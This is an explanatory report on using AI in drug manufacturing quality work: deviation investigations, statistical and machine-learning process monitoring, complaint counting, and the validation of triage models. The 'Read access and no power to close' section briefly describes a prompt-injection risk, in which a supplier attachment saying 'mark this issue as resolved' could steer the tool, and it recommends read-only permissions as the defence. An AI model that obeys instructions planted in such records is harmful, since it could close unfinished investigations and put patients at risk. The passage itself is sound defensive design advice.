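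A correct answer can also rest on poor reasoning. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite OpenRCA 2.0, in which AI agents found a correct cause 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. This matters in a drug factory because an inspector will ask how the team knows the cause. Lu and colleagues examined 5,000 investigations by AI agents and traced wrong answers to omitted evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning. In one run, the agent reached the faulty program but never looked at its measurements, and blamed the program that showed the symptom. When Lu and colleagues added software checks on evidence and reasoning, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

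Drug deviations are probably harder to diagnose than software faults. Bi and colleagues excluded cases where they could find no evidence of the fault in the data, which is reasonable for a test, but missing evidence is a common problem in factories. An assistant diagnosing software faults also chooses from a list of components, whereas the cause of a drug deviation may be a habit, a badly worded instruction or a supplier's change. The 89% is therefore better read as what is possible with good data than as a forecast for medicines.

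### What engineers found useful

An assistant can be useful even when its diagnosis is wrong. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to explain why overnight product tests had failed at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. Six practitioners rated its reports on two real failures. They often found the evidence section more useful than the diagnosis because it led them to the relevant log entries, even when they rejected the proposed cause. They saw little value in reports on familiar failures and found the stated confidence hard to interpret.

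The researchers also ran the assistant 120 times. The simpler of its two versions took about 40 seconds per report and gave the same conclusion more consistently, but Jansson and colleagues point out that repeated runs can produce the same wrong cause. The study cannot show that the assistant was accurate or saved time, because the researchers had no independently confirmed causes to compare its answers with and did not time engineers doing the work by hand. Even the study's finding about evidence is tentative, because it involved only six participants and two failures. The finding does fit the mixing example well, where the three old cases were useful leads but not enough to close the investigation.

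### Checking what the tool writes

Invented facts are the easiest problem to catch. Software can compare every number, date, name and batch code in the draft with the source records and highlight any that don't appear there. This won't catch a real fact that the model has attached to the wrong event, so the investigator should also open the link behind each statement the conclusion depends on. For the mixer, that might be five statements out of 40.

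Missing evidence is harder to notice because there is no link to open. The factory can list the records that every investigation of an equipment step must cover, such as the batch record, equipment log, maintenance log, training file and roster. The draft should show which of these the tool has read. In the mixing case, the specialist would have known to fetch the maintenance log herself if the draft had marked it "not connected".

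Even careful investigators can anchor on the first explanation they hear. A Westermo practitioner described how this might happen if the assistant called part of a log normal: "you might not even think about looking there." The best check is for the team to write down its own possible causes, and what would rule each one out, before opening the tool's list. The team can then use the tool to challenge its favourite cause, the devil's advocate role that Mayer-Negm's interviewees preferred. This takes extra time, so a factory might reserve it for major and critical deviations.

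The manager who approves a report could once spot a poor investigation at a glance, because the report was poor too, perhaps two lines ending in "operator retrained". A language model can turn those two lines into two well-organised pages, which makes a poor investigation harder to spot. The manager should therefore start with a bare list of the proposed causes, the evidence for and against each, the people interviewed and any physical test. For the mixer, the obvious test is to let the timer run out and see whether the motor stops, and a well-written report does not make up for skipping it.

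### Read access and no power to close

A drafting tool needs to read many records but doesn't need to change any of them. The investigator can delete a bad draft. But if the tool closes a deviation before anyone has finished the investigation, the record leaves everybody's work list, the cause remains, and the Qualified Person may certify the batch based on that unfinished investigation. Closing a deviation is also an approval, for which a named person must be accountable.

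The limit should be built into the software's permissions. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, Codex had written rules, including one against modifying the data, but such a rule works only as long as the model follows it. Westermo's assistant had only the tools it needed to look up test information and retrieve logs. A factory can do the same by giving the drafting tool its own account with read-only access and saving its drafts outside the official record. An investigator then copies the text she accepts into the record under her own name, and the quality system allows closure only with an authorised person's signature.

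Limiting a language model's permissions also protects against instructions hidden in documents. The model receives records and commands as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a supplier's attachment, such as "mark this issue as resolved", might influence what the model does. If it has read-only access, the worst result is a misleading draft.

Read access can also be too narrow. The tool in the invented example missed the failing timer because it could search old deviations but not the maintenance log. Giving it every record in the factory, however, would expose personal information in rosters and training files that many investigators have no right to see. The tool should be able to open only the records its user may open, and it should list every record it reads so that an approver can check whether it opened the maintenance log.

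## Detecting quality signals in process data and complaints

A deviation investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In the invented tablet factory, the batches mixed for 14.8 and 14.9 minutes stayed within the limit, so nobody opened a deviation. Monitoring is supposed to catch batches like these while they are still only a quality signal and pass them to someone who can find the cause.

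The routine search for such patterns is called continued process verification in the United States and ongoing process verification in the EU. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) explains that it has traditionally relied on periodic sampling and statistics on past data, which can miss small shifts as they emerge. A yearly review might have found the two long mixing times months later, while a chart updated after every batch would have shown the first one the same day.

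Monitoring software can only show that a batch is unusual, not whether the difference matters to a patient. An unusually pure batch sets off the same alarm as an unusually impure one.

### One chart for each parameter

A control chart plots one measurement for each batch against alarm lines, usually set three standard deviations from the mean. The alarm lines are based on past process performance, while the approved limits are based on product requirements, so a batch can fall outside the alarm lines and still be good.

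If the measurements follow a bell curve, 0.27% of the points from a healthy process, or about one in 370, fall outside the lines by chance. The chance of a false alarm in a batch grows with the number of parameters charted. With 50 independent parameters, the chance that all of them stay inside is 0.9973^50, or 87.4%, so 12.6% of healthy batches set off at least one false alarm. If the invented factory makes 1,000 batches a year, that is about 126 batches. Real parameters are often related, and when they are, the false alarms occur in fewer batches but several at a time.

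These charts catch sudden jumps well but are slow to catch small shifts. If the mixer's average time moves by one standard deviation, from 14.0 to 14.2 minutes, a three-sigma chart takes 44 batches on average to raise an alarm. *Method for Detecting Disorder of a Nonlinear Dynamic Plant* describes two kinds of chart that are more sensitive to small shifts, CUSUM and EWMA. An EWMA chart plots a running average that gives recent batches more weight. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of small excesses. A common version subtracts 0.5 from each batch's distance above the average, measured in standard deviations, and adds the result to the total, which cannot fall below zero. After the mixer's shift, the total grows by about 0.5 per batch, so it passes an alarm level of 5 after roughly ten batches.

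### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Separate charts also miss faults that show up only in how two measurements relate. Suppose two temperatures in the invented factory's granule dryer normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On a warm day, both are two standard deviations above average. On another day, one is two standard deviations above and the other is two below. Neither temperature crosses its own alarm line on either day, but the second combination is very unusual for this dryer and might mean that a probe is failing.

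Hotelling's T² measures how unusual a combination is. For two measurements z₁ and z₂, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with correlation r, the formula is:

T² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2 × r × z₁ × z₂) / (1 − r²)

The warm day scores (4 + 4 − 7.2) / 0.19 = 4.2. The strange day scores (4 + 4 + 7.2) / 0.19 = 80. A limit of 11.8 gives the same 0.27% false-alarm rate as one ordinary chart, so only the strange day sets off an alarm.

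In *Multivariate control charts based on Mahalanobis distance for bivariate quality monitoring*, Ijiri, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) used a spreadsheet to apply this formula to real laboratory results. One product was a tablet containing ritonavir and lopinavir, whose measured amounts had a correlation of 0.99 over 30 lots. They used 20 lots to set the limits and monitored the other ten, and one lot exceeded the combined chart's action limit. They then reshuffled the lots 10,000 times. The combined chart raised at least one action-level alarm in 54–57% of the reshuffles, depending on how they set its limit, compared with 0% for ritonavir's own chart and 2% for lopinavir's.

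It is hard to tell whether those alarms were justified. Two of the 30 lots contained clearly more of both drugs than any other. A random split puts at least one of them among the ten monitored lots 56% of the time, which probably explains most of the alarms. When both fall among the 20 reference lots, the chart treats them as normal. Nobody had confirmed a fault in either lot, and Ijiri and colleagues caution that their data do not prove the chart can detect faults.

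#### From two measurements to 50

With 50 measurements, manufacturers usually simplify the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few combinations of measurements that account for most of the normal variation. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes PCA and related methods as the cornerstone of fault detection in industrial practice. T² then measures how far a batch has moved along these combinations, and a residual statistic, Q, measures the part of the batch's data that they cannot reproduce.

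Monitoring needs both T² and Q, as the dryer example shows. If the model keeps only one combination, "both temperatures rise together", the warm day still has a T² of 4.2 and a Q of zero. But the strange day now has a T² of zero, because its two temperatures cancel out. All of its abnormality appears in Q, which is 8 compared with a normal average of 0.1, so a factory that monitored only T² would miss it. *Multivariate Monitoring Workflow for Formulation, Fill and Finish Processes* uses T² with a similar residual distance to look for outlying batches in sterile filtration and freeze-drying.

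Two statistics, each with a 0.27% false-alarm rate, would give the invented factory about five false alarms in 1,000 batches instead of 126. But combining the measurements can hide a fault in one of them. If the 50 measurements are independent and one is four standard deviations off, its own chart raises an alarm at once, while a T² covering all 50 averages about 65, below its limit of 82. A factory should therefore keep separate charts for its few most critical parameters.

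### What machine learning adds and costs

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) distinguishes fault detection, which looks for known kinds of failure, from anomaly detection, which looks for new departures from normal. Drug factories have few failed batches to train a model on, so anomaly detection, which needs only normal batches for training, is often the only realistic choice.

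Machine learning can also model curved relationships. PCA assumes that measurements move together along straight lines, but the oxygen demand of a cell culture may rise, level off and then fall. An autoencoder is a neural network that can model such curves. It compresses a set of measurements into a few numbers and then estimates the originals from them. After training on normal batches, it reproduces normal measurements well and abnormal ones badly, so a large error is a warning, much as a large Q is.

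Machine learning can also help monitor processes whose normal readings change over time. In *Enhancing Pharmaceutical Batch Processes Monitoring with Predictive LSTM-Based Framework*, Antonucci, Bonanni and colleagues used data from a GSK plant that grows cells to make a protein. The plant recorded ten variables every five minutes, including acidity, dissolved oxygen and pressure. Batches varied in length because each ended when it had made enough protein. Padding them to equal length would have introduced artificial readings, so the researchers stacked the readings of all the batches in one long table and trained an autoencoder with a memory for earlier readings. A second network forecast the next readings so that the autoencoder could check those too.

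AI can also analyze free text, which control charts cannot. For example, a language model can group a complaint about "crumbly pills" with similar ones.

The most obvious drawback is the need for data. Antonucci and colleagues had 14 batches for training and six for testing, and all 20 had run under normal conditions, so they are weak evidence of how well the model finds faults. *A Review on Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Monoclonal Antibody Manufacturing* describes how a computer can extend a short production history by generating artificial batches from the few real ones. This may make the calculations more stable, but the generator has little information about normal variation that the real batches never showed.

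Alarm limits are also harder to set for an autoencoder. A known formula gives the limit for T² if the data are roughly bell-shaped, but Antonucci and colleagues explain that an autoencoder does not meet the formula's assumptions. They instead compared each error with the median of recent errors. This kind of threshold works well when a process's normal level shifts, but it could also adjust to a slow deterioration and fail to trigger an alarm.

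Finally, an autoencoder's alarm takes more work to explain. With PCA, an engineer can calculate each measurement's contribution to T² or Q directly. In the fermentation study described below, the researchers had to train a second model to predict the autoencoder's errors and then explain that second model, so their explanation is only as accurate as the second model's predictions.

### When a control chart is enough

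At the Basel workshop that Busse and colleagues describe, participants preferred statistical control charts for simple, well-understood processes, because people can interpret them and regulators accept them. They saw more value in AI for processes with many variables whose relationships nobody fully understands. Some argued that AI could also help where data are too scarce for a control chart, as in treatments made for a single patient, by drawing on prior knowledge.

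The argument for charts is strong in the tablet factory because the mixer has one critical setting, its healthy range is known, and an operator can see on paper why the 14.8-minute batch stands out. An autoencoder would require a validation project without adding any information. The factory would do better to spend that effort making sure someone looks at the chart every day.

A more flexible model does not always detect more. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) tested PCA and an autoencoder, the more flexible of the two, on data from an olefins plant, which makes chemicals for plastics. Both responded strongly to shutdowns and start-ups but only weakly to minor instabilities, which are closer to what a quality unit hopes to catch early.

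A manufacturer can also use a hybrid model, which uses equations from chemistry and physics for the known part of a process and learns the rest from data. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* describes such models and cites studies in which they detected faults better than models based on equations or data alone. Someone must still understand the process well enough to write the equations.

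### Tests on real batches

Two recent studies tested detection on real faults, though neither identifies its product as a medicine.

Pennington, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial batch process online fault detection using machine learning*, studied 13 batches from an unnamed industry, three of them faulty. Each batch ran for at least 3,000 minutes, and an infrared instrument measured eight components every 2.1 minutes. The faults became visible in the raw data at about 1,000 minutes, when it was no longer worth aborting the batches. Ordinary PCA separated the faulty batches from the normal ones at 638 minutes. The method the researchers rated highest, which fitted smooth curves to the last 100 readings before applying PCA, separated them at 407 minutes, about ten hours before the faults were visible. A plain autoencoder did no better than ordinary PCA, but one that received the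 last 100 readings did much better. Using the history of the process seems to have helped more than using a neural network.

That lead time is probably optimistic. The researchers chose the detection window that best separated the faulty batches from the normal ones, but operators monitoring a live batch don't know which kind it is. The best method raised no false alarms in that window, but only two of the ten normal batches were new to the model. A method that gave false alarms on half of all normal batches would still have a one-in-four chance of raising none on two batches.

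In *Methodology for contamination detection and reduction in fermentation processes using machine learning*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 246 fermentations at a Virginia plant of the biotechnology company Novonesis, 23 of them contaminated. They summarised each batch in 264 numbers, such as its average pressure and highest temperature. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal batches, found all 23 contaminated batches and wrongly flagged one of the 223 normal ones. An autoencoder also found all 23 but wrongly flagged 26 normal ones.

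These figures look inflated. The results cover all 246 batches, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the model seems to have been tested on normal batches that it had learned from. A boundary drawn very tightly around those batches would score almost perfectly here but flag most new batches, good or bad. The study also compares the models with three-sigma limits on three variables, and reports that these limits found 67.3% of the 23 contaminated batches. No whole number of batches gives that percentage, so the comparison deserves little weight.

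The summary numbers also describe a finished batch, so the model could help stop a contaminated batch from going further. The study provides no evidence that it could give a warning while the batch was still running.

| Study | Data | Faults | Faults found | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington and colleagues, best method | 13 industrial batches | 3, real | 3 | 0 of 10 normal batches | About 10 hours before the fault was visible |
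| Nguyen and colleagues, best method | 246 fermentation batches | 23, real | 23 | 1 of 223 normal batches | None shown |
| Ijiri and colleagues, ritonavir and lopinavir tablets | 30 lots | None confirmed | Not measurable | 1 lot flagged, cause unknown | None shown |

Much of the other research uses simulated faults. In *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, for example, a neural network monitoring a simulated chemical plant had a false alarm rate of 0.97% and took 5.6 samples on average to detect a fault. In a simulation, researchers know exactly when each fault began, which they rarely know for real batches, but the results depend heavily on the faults they choose. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) compares several methods on a simulated benchmark. Every method detected fault 1 in more than 98% of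 the faulty samples, and none detected fault 3 in more than about 8%. For fault 4, the detection rate ranged from 0% to over 99%, depending on the method. An average over such faults is a poor guide to how well a method will detect the fault that occurs in a particular factory.

### Complaints

Complaints can reveal problems that the factory's own tests missed. The manufacturer has to act on a few of them after a single report, such as when a patient finds the wrong tablet in a bottle. Milder complaints mean little individually, so it is useful to count them.

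Software first has to recognise which complaints belong together. In an invented example, seven people complain in one month about "chipped tablets", "powder in the bottle", "half a pill" and "crumbly pills". A keyword count would find four small groups. An embedding model, like those used to search old deviations, can place all seven complaints close together. A person can then check the group and name it "broken tablets". The factory should then keep its groups fixed for a while. If the software regroups every complaint each month, a count may rise only because the software changed which complaints belong to that group.

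The next step is to compare the count with the expected number. Suppose the factory normally receives two complaints about broken tablets a month. If complaints arrive independently, seven or more would come by chance in about 0.5% of months, so seven is a signal. But the expected number depends on sales, and without sales figures, the company could mistake higher sales for a defect. If it sold twice as many tablets as usual, it should expect four complaints, and seven or more would come by chance in 11% of months.

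A factory that watches 100 combinations of product and complaint at that 0.5% level will still get a false signal about every two months. News coverage can also raise the number of complaints even when the tablets have not changed. Someone therefore has to look at the actual complaints, and ideally at the returned tablets, before drawing a conclusion.

The greatest weakness of complaints is that they arrive late. A bottle may spend months in warehouses and pharmacies before a patient opens it. Suppose complaints about a tablet take four months on average to arrive, and the factory makes ten batches a month. About 40 more batches may have the same fault by the time anybody notices. Staff should count complaints by date of manufacture, since those received in one month can come from batches made over a whole year.

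Counting that way makes the newest batches look better than they are, because some of their complaints have not arrived yet. If half of all complaints arrive within four months, a four-month-old batch with three complaints will probably end up with about six. The factory should compare its count with the counts older batches had at the same age.

### Microbes in clean rooms

Manufacturers of sterile medicines also monitor their clean rooms for microbes. Staff collect samples from air, surfaces and gloves on nutrient plates, incubate the plates for several days and count the colonies. Most counts in a good clean room are zero, so ordinary control charts work badly on this data.

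Suppose a clean room averages one colony for every 20 samples, or 0.05 per sample. The standard deviation is about 0.22, which puts the chart's upper three-sigma line at 0.72. Any sample with a single colony crosses that line, and about 5% of samples have one, which is 18 times the chart's intended false-alarm rate. It makes more sense to count how many samples show any growth over a longer period. If the factory takes 200 samples a month, it should expect about ten with growth, and 20 would be very unlikely by chance.

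A normal total can still hide a pattern, though. Ten colonies may be ordinary background if they belong to ten unrelated species and are scattered over the building, but they suggest a common source if they are all one species and near the same door. Software can search for such clusters by species, room, date and work team, which is tedious to do by hand. A microbiologist should still interpret the results, because a search over many combinations will turn up a few coincidences. The plates take days to incubate, so batches made in the meantime may already be affected when the signal appears.

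### What to do with an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it sensibly. Suppose a chart in the invented factory had raised an alarm for the batch that mixed for 14.8 minutes. A process engineer would first confirm the data by comparing the mixer's own log with the batch record and checking that the clock was right and that the entry belonged to that batch. If a faulty sensor caused the alarm, the alarm still matters, because the sensor's earlier readings may be wrong too. Confirming a laboratory result means looking for an error in the work, not repeating the test until it gives a normal number.

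She would then look for a cause. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests an AI system for running a simulated chemical plant, ranks the measurements by how much each contributes to T² and Q. Such a ranking shows the engineer where to start, but the measurement that moved most may be a consequence of the fault. The mixer has only one measurement, so she would ask what has changed since mixing took 14.0 minutes. The maintenance log contains a note about a sticking timer.

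The next decision is whether to open a deviation. *Time series data with and without anomalies from a continuous distillation plant* distinguishes a disturbance, which is routine variation that the plant is designed to manage, from an anomaly, which routine variation cannot explain and which usually requires someone to intervene. A timer that no longer stops the motor is an anomaly, even though 14.8 minutes is within the approved limit. The factory should write down beforehand which signals require a deviation. Otherwise the decision may depend on how busy people are, and they can easily justify doing nothing when a batch has passed all its limits.

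If the engineer dismisses the alarm, she should record her name, what she checked and why she concluded that no action was needed. "No impact" is too vague to be useful later, but "Log and batch record agree, timer tested, motor stopped on time" shows the next engineer what was ruled out. Dismissals are also useful data, because if three people blame the same sensor within a month, that sensor is probably faulty.

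Urgency depends on whether the batch is still running. *OperAItor* estimates the time left before a limit is reached by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If the invented dryer is at 60°C, its limit is 62°C and it is warming by 0.1°C a minute, about 20 minutes remain. The paper describes this as a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction, because the rate may change at any time. In some plants a closed-loop controller will already have corrected the temperature, and the engineer then has to ask why so much correction was needed.

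### Too many alarms

This procedure takes time, and false alarms can use up all the time available. Suppose each alarm in the invented factory needs half a day to check properly. The 50 separate charts raise false alarms on 126 batches a year, and nine more batches have a real problem. Checking all 135 takes about 68 working days. An engineer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 93% of the time but would miss all nine problems.

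This can happen without anyone being lazy. After 20 false alarms in a row, "sensor fluctuation" is a reasonable guess, and soon people write it before looking at the log. They stop searching for causes because they usually find none. The dismissals become copies of one another, and the file shows all 135 alarms as reviewed and signed.

Making the system more sensitive can make it less effective because it raises more false alarms. If the factory tightened its alarm limits to two standard deviations to get earlier warnings, about 90% of healthy batches would have at least one false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues tried isolation forest, which found every contaminated batch but also flagged about 212 of the 223 normal ones, nearly the same result as investigating every batch.

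A high detection rate can be meaningless by itself, because an alarm that is on most of the time will also be on after a fault begins, and this will count as a detection. In *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, researchers added artificial drift to readings from air sensors. The carbon dioxide alarm was active for 34% of healthy samples on average, and for 87% on one device.

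The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common real problems are. About 9% of the batches in the fermentation study were contaminated. If the study's autoencoder kept the same error rates at a plant where only 1% of batches are contaminated, it would raise about 115 false alarms in 1,000 batches while finding ten contaminated ones.

Some false alarms are easy to remove. *OperAItor* confirms a fault only after a statistic has exceeded its limit for three samples in a row. With a sample every half minute and a 99% limit, one statistic would cross its limit by chance about 29 times a day, but three crossings in a row are much rarer. The rule delays confirmation by about a minute. On a chart with one point per batch, it would let two more batches through before anyone looked, so it suits only frequent measurements.

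A factory can also group alarms that have a common cause. If a cooling water failure triggers alarms on 12 charts, staff should receive one alarm with the 12 measurements attached. Replacing most of the separate charts with T² and Q charts reduces the number of alarms further, but critical parameters should keep their own charts.

A useful starting point is the number of alarms that people can investigate properly. If the engineer has time for one a week and the factory wants to leave half of that time for real problems, it can accept about 25 false alarms a year. Spread over 50,000 points, that is 0.05% per point, which puts the alarm lines at about 3.5 standard deviations instead of three. Some small shifts will then take longer to find. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* describes the same conflict between catching more anomalies and raising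 fewer false alarms. The quality unit should approve the wider lines under change control and record the reasons. Otherwise, tired staff will decide for themselves which alarms to ignore, and they may well dismiss the one from the sticking timer.

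## Testing a model before it is used

A drug maker that wants to give a model a critical task must first show that it works on records that weren't used to develop it. Many published tests don't show this, because the researchers chose a setting after seeing the results or tested the model on batches used to train it. Draft Annex 22 devotes more of its six pages to testing than to any other subject. It would require a manufacturer to describe the inputs, set the pass marks, collect independent test data, verify the correct answers, run the test, examine the errors, and then approve or reject the model.

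### Setting the pass marks first

The description of a model's intended use already covers the records it may receive. Under the draft, manufacturers should also divide these records into subgroups where relevant, for example by site, equipment, product or severity, because a model can perform well on average but fail on one group. At the packaging site that Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, a test broken down by site would have revealed the low grades before launch, or shown that there were no test records from that site.

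Someone who knows the process then chooses the pass marks, and the company approves them before the test begins. Overall accuracy is a bad measure for rare events. At the invented factory, a model that never graded anything critical would still correctly classify 97% of deviations as critical or not. The draft's suggested measures include sensitivity and specificity, which would reveal this failure because the model would identify none of the critical deviations.

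The pass mark must also be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so that the model doesn't make the factory worse at finding serious problems. As Bhandari points out, setting this pass mark requires measuring how well people do the job today.

To set a baseline for the model, the factory needs a separate panel to regrade old cases. It can then score both the specialists and the model against the panel's grades. If the specialists' own past grades were used as the correct answers, the specialists would score 100% by definition and no model could beat them. If the specialists caught 54 of the 60 deviations that the panel graded critical, the model has to catch at least 90%. The factory should set a minimum score for each important measure, because a model could raise fewer false flags than people do while missing more critical cases.

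### Keeping the test data apart

A model can memorise details of its training records that do not hold for new ones, which is called overfitting. Testing it on the same records would give it too high a score, so draft Annex 22 requires test data that nobody used in development. A manufacturer can set records aside before training starts or collect new ones after it ends. If it sets records aside, the developers must never have had access to them, and the manufacturer must keep the only copies in a controlled store that logs every access.

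The separation extends to staff because a developer who has seen the test data can unintentionally use that knowledge in training the model. Suppose she sees the model miss a test report about "residue" on a tablet press and adds ten residue reports to the training data. The model now passes because it was trained on that word, but nobody knows whether it would catch another unfamiliar one. If a company is too small for full separation, the draft lets someone who may have seen the test data work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

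The manufacturer must record how many times it has used each set of test data. If a weak model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a team tests ten such versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Splitting old deviation reports at random between training and testing can make a model look better than it is, because reports of the same fault may end up in both sets. One faulty mixer may produce four reports, and if three go into training, the model will probably recognise the fourth. Under the draft's rule for physical objects, a vial used to train an inspection model should not normally be reused in its final test. The same reasoning suggests keeping all reports of one fault in the same set or, more simply, testing on the most recent year of reports.

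In a drug factory, "validation" means proving that a process or system does its job, but AI developers use "validation data" to help them choose between versions of a model during development. A supplier's "validation accuracy" may therefore come from data that shaped the product. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) calls this "tuning data".

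### Verifying the right answers

Each test record needs a label, which is the grade the model should give it. The draft asks for a process that makes the labels very reliable, such as independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. At the invented factory, two specialists from another site could grade each record separately using the finished investigation, and a third could settle disagreements. The model would see only what the operator wrote that night.

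Labels have to be more accurate than the model they test. If 1% of the cases labelled critical are not actually critical, a perfect model tested on 300 of them will appear to miss about three, which is enough to fail a strict pass mark.

After a test, a team may go back over the model's misses and correct any labels that turn out to be wrong. This can only raise the score, because nobody rechecks the wrong labels that happened to agree with the model. Settling the labels before the test is better. If a later correction is unavoidable, the team should also recheck a similar number of apparent successes.

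Leaving out awkward records has a similar effect. Blank fields, bad spelling and mixed languages are normal in records written on a night shift, and excluding those records makes the test easier than the work the model will actually do. The draft requires the manufacturer to document and justify every exclusion, and to specify any text cleaning in advance.

### How many critical deviations are enough

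The draft calls for enough test data, overall and in each subgroup, to give "adequate statistical confidence", but it doesn't specify a confidence level. A common choice is 95%, which means a model below the claimed standard would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would find n critical deviations in a row with probability 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. If the threshold is 5%, the smallest test that can support a claim of at least 95% sensitivity therefore has 59 critical deviations, and the model has to find all of them.

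If the plan allows one miss, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. For n cases, the sum must not exceed 5%:

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 93. The same method gives the other rows of the table. The figures in years are based on an assumed rate of 60 critical deviations a year.

| Claimed sensitivity | Misses allowed | Critical cases needed | Years of records | Chance that a model with a true sensitivity of 99.5% passes |
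|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 59 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 95% | 1 | 93 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 95% | 2 | 124 | 2.1 | 98% |
| 99% | 0 | 299 | 5.0 | 22% |
| 99% | 1 | 473 | 7.9 | 32% |

The last column shows how often a good model would fail by chance when the test allows no misses. A model that misses only one critical deviation in 200 would fail the 59-case test about a quarter of the time and would usually fail the 299-case test. Allowing one or two misses makes a good model more likely to pass without making it easier for a bad one, but the test then needs more records.

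At one setting, the triage tool finds 57 of 60 critical deviations. That is 95% of the sample, but it supports only a claim of at least about 88% sensitivity, with 95% confidence. At the other setting, it finds 59 of 60, which supports a claim of at least about 92%. Neither result would be enough for a factory that needed to show 95% sensitivity.

The team has to choose the number of test cases and the number of misses allowed before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 59 cases with no misses, the model misses one, and the team adds 34 cases so that it can apply the standard of 93 cases with one miss instead. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

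All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Ten reports by one operator about the same broken seal are closer to one test than to ten.

Showing that a model does not raise too many false flags is much easier. The factory has 1,940 non-critical deviations a year, enough to measure a specificity of 80% to within about two percentage points.

### When there are not enough cases

A company with five similar factories could pool their records and collect 300 critical deviations in a year. But the pooled result is an average across the sites, and the biggest site dominates it. If the sites grade deviations by different standards, the panel also has to regrade them all before the result is meaningful. A supplier that quotes one accuracy figure for all its customers has pooled sites too, usually without showing the buyer how the model performed at factories like the buyer's. Draft Annex 22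 expects the manufacturer to have and review the test documentation even when a supplier did the testing.

Experts can write extra test cases, which is the only quick way to test a model on events the factory has never had, such as two strengths of the same tablet in one bottle. But like the simulated findings in the test of WinAI, the audit tool, written cases tend to be clearer than real reports, and they cover only failures the experts can imagine. The draft does not recommend generating test data or labels, for instance with generative AI, and calls for full justification from anyone who does. Written cases are useful for finding faults in a model, but the factory should report them separately and not count them towards the 59.

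The manufacturer can also claim a lower sensitivity. Showing 90% takes only 29 critical cases with no misses, or half a year of records. But a model that misses one critical deviation in ten may be worse than the specialists, in which case it fails the "no decrease" rule. Restricting the model to one area, such as mixing and drying, makes the inputs more uniform but leaves even fewer critical cases for the test. If fixed rules catch the obvious critical deviations first, the manufacturer has to test the model on the difficult ones that remain, and there may be only 20 of those a year.

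Of these, a narrower claim is usually the most honest, because readers can see the weakness in the claim itself. A specialist who reads "shown to find at least 90%" knows roughly how much the tool may miss. The draft also accepts less testing where a person makes the decision, if the company monitors how consistently that person performs.

### Running the test and reading the errors

Before the test, the company approves a plan that contains the intended use, the measures and pass marks, a reference to the test data, every step of the test and the calculation method. The team then freezes the model and runs it on all the records. The draft requires the company to document and investigate any departure from the plan, including leaving out some of the data.

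The system should log the model's confidence score for each record, if the model produces one. Testers can use the scores to check whether the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies. They can also find critical deviations that the model only narrowly caught, which a count of hits and misses would not show.

The draft suggests that the manufacturer consider letting the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The reasoning is that a specialist who sees no prediction has to think about the record herself, whereas a guess may mislead her. The team has to decide beforehand how to score these cases. Suppose a model flags 52 of 60 critical deviations, misses one and calls seven undecided. Leaving out the undecided cases gives a sensitivity of 98% (52 of 53), and counting them as misses gives 87%. If the procedure sends every undecided record for in-depth review, it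 is fair to count them as flagged, which gives 98% again (59 of 60). The plan should also limit how many records the model may leave undecided, since it could otherwise avoid mistakes by leaving them all undecided.

An "undecided" option does not catch every unfamiliar record. A classifier given a report full of unknown words may rely on its starting assumption that most deviations are minor, and grade the report minor with high confidence. Detecting such records requires a separate check, such as whether the room and equipment appeared in the training data.

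The invented factory's test might come out as follows. The last column gives the highest sensitivity that each result supports with 95% confidence.

| Subgroup | Critical deviations | Found | Observed sensitivity | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and drying | 24 | 24 | 100% | 88% |
| Pressing and coating | 20 | 19 | 95% | 78% |
| Packing | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% |
| Cleaning and storage | 6 | 6 | 100% | 61% |
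| All | 60 | 57 | 95% | 88% |

The model missed two of the ten in packing, a possible problem that the overall figure does not show. Two misses could be bad luck, so someone has to read the reports. One reads "leaflet count out by 4" and the other "carton code differs from order". Both events turned out to be product mix-ups, but neither report contains an alarming word. This looks like a real weakness, because packing staff will keep writing such reports. The perfect score in cleaning and storage offers little reassurance because it rests on only six cases.

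If the factory required proof of 95% sensitivity, the model has failed. The developers can add packing reports to the training data and try again, but they now know what is in this test set, so the new version needs a fresh one. With 60 critical deviations a year, replacing the test set after each failure takes about a year. The factory could instead drop packing from the intended use. The model would then have caught 49 of 50 critical deviations, which supports a claim of only 91% sensitivity, and even that figure is biased upward because the factory chose the exclusion after seeing the errors.

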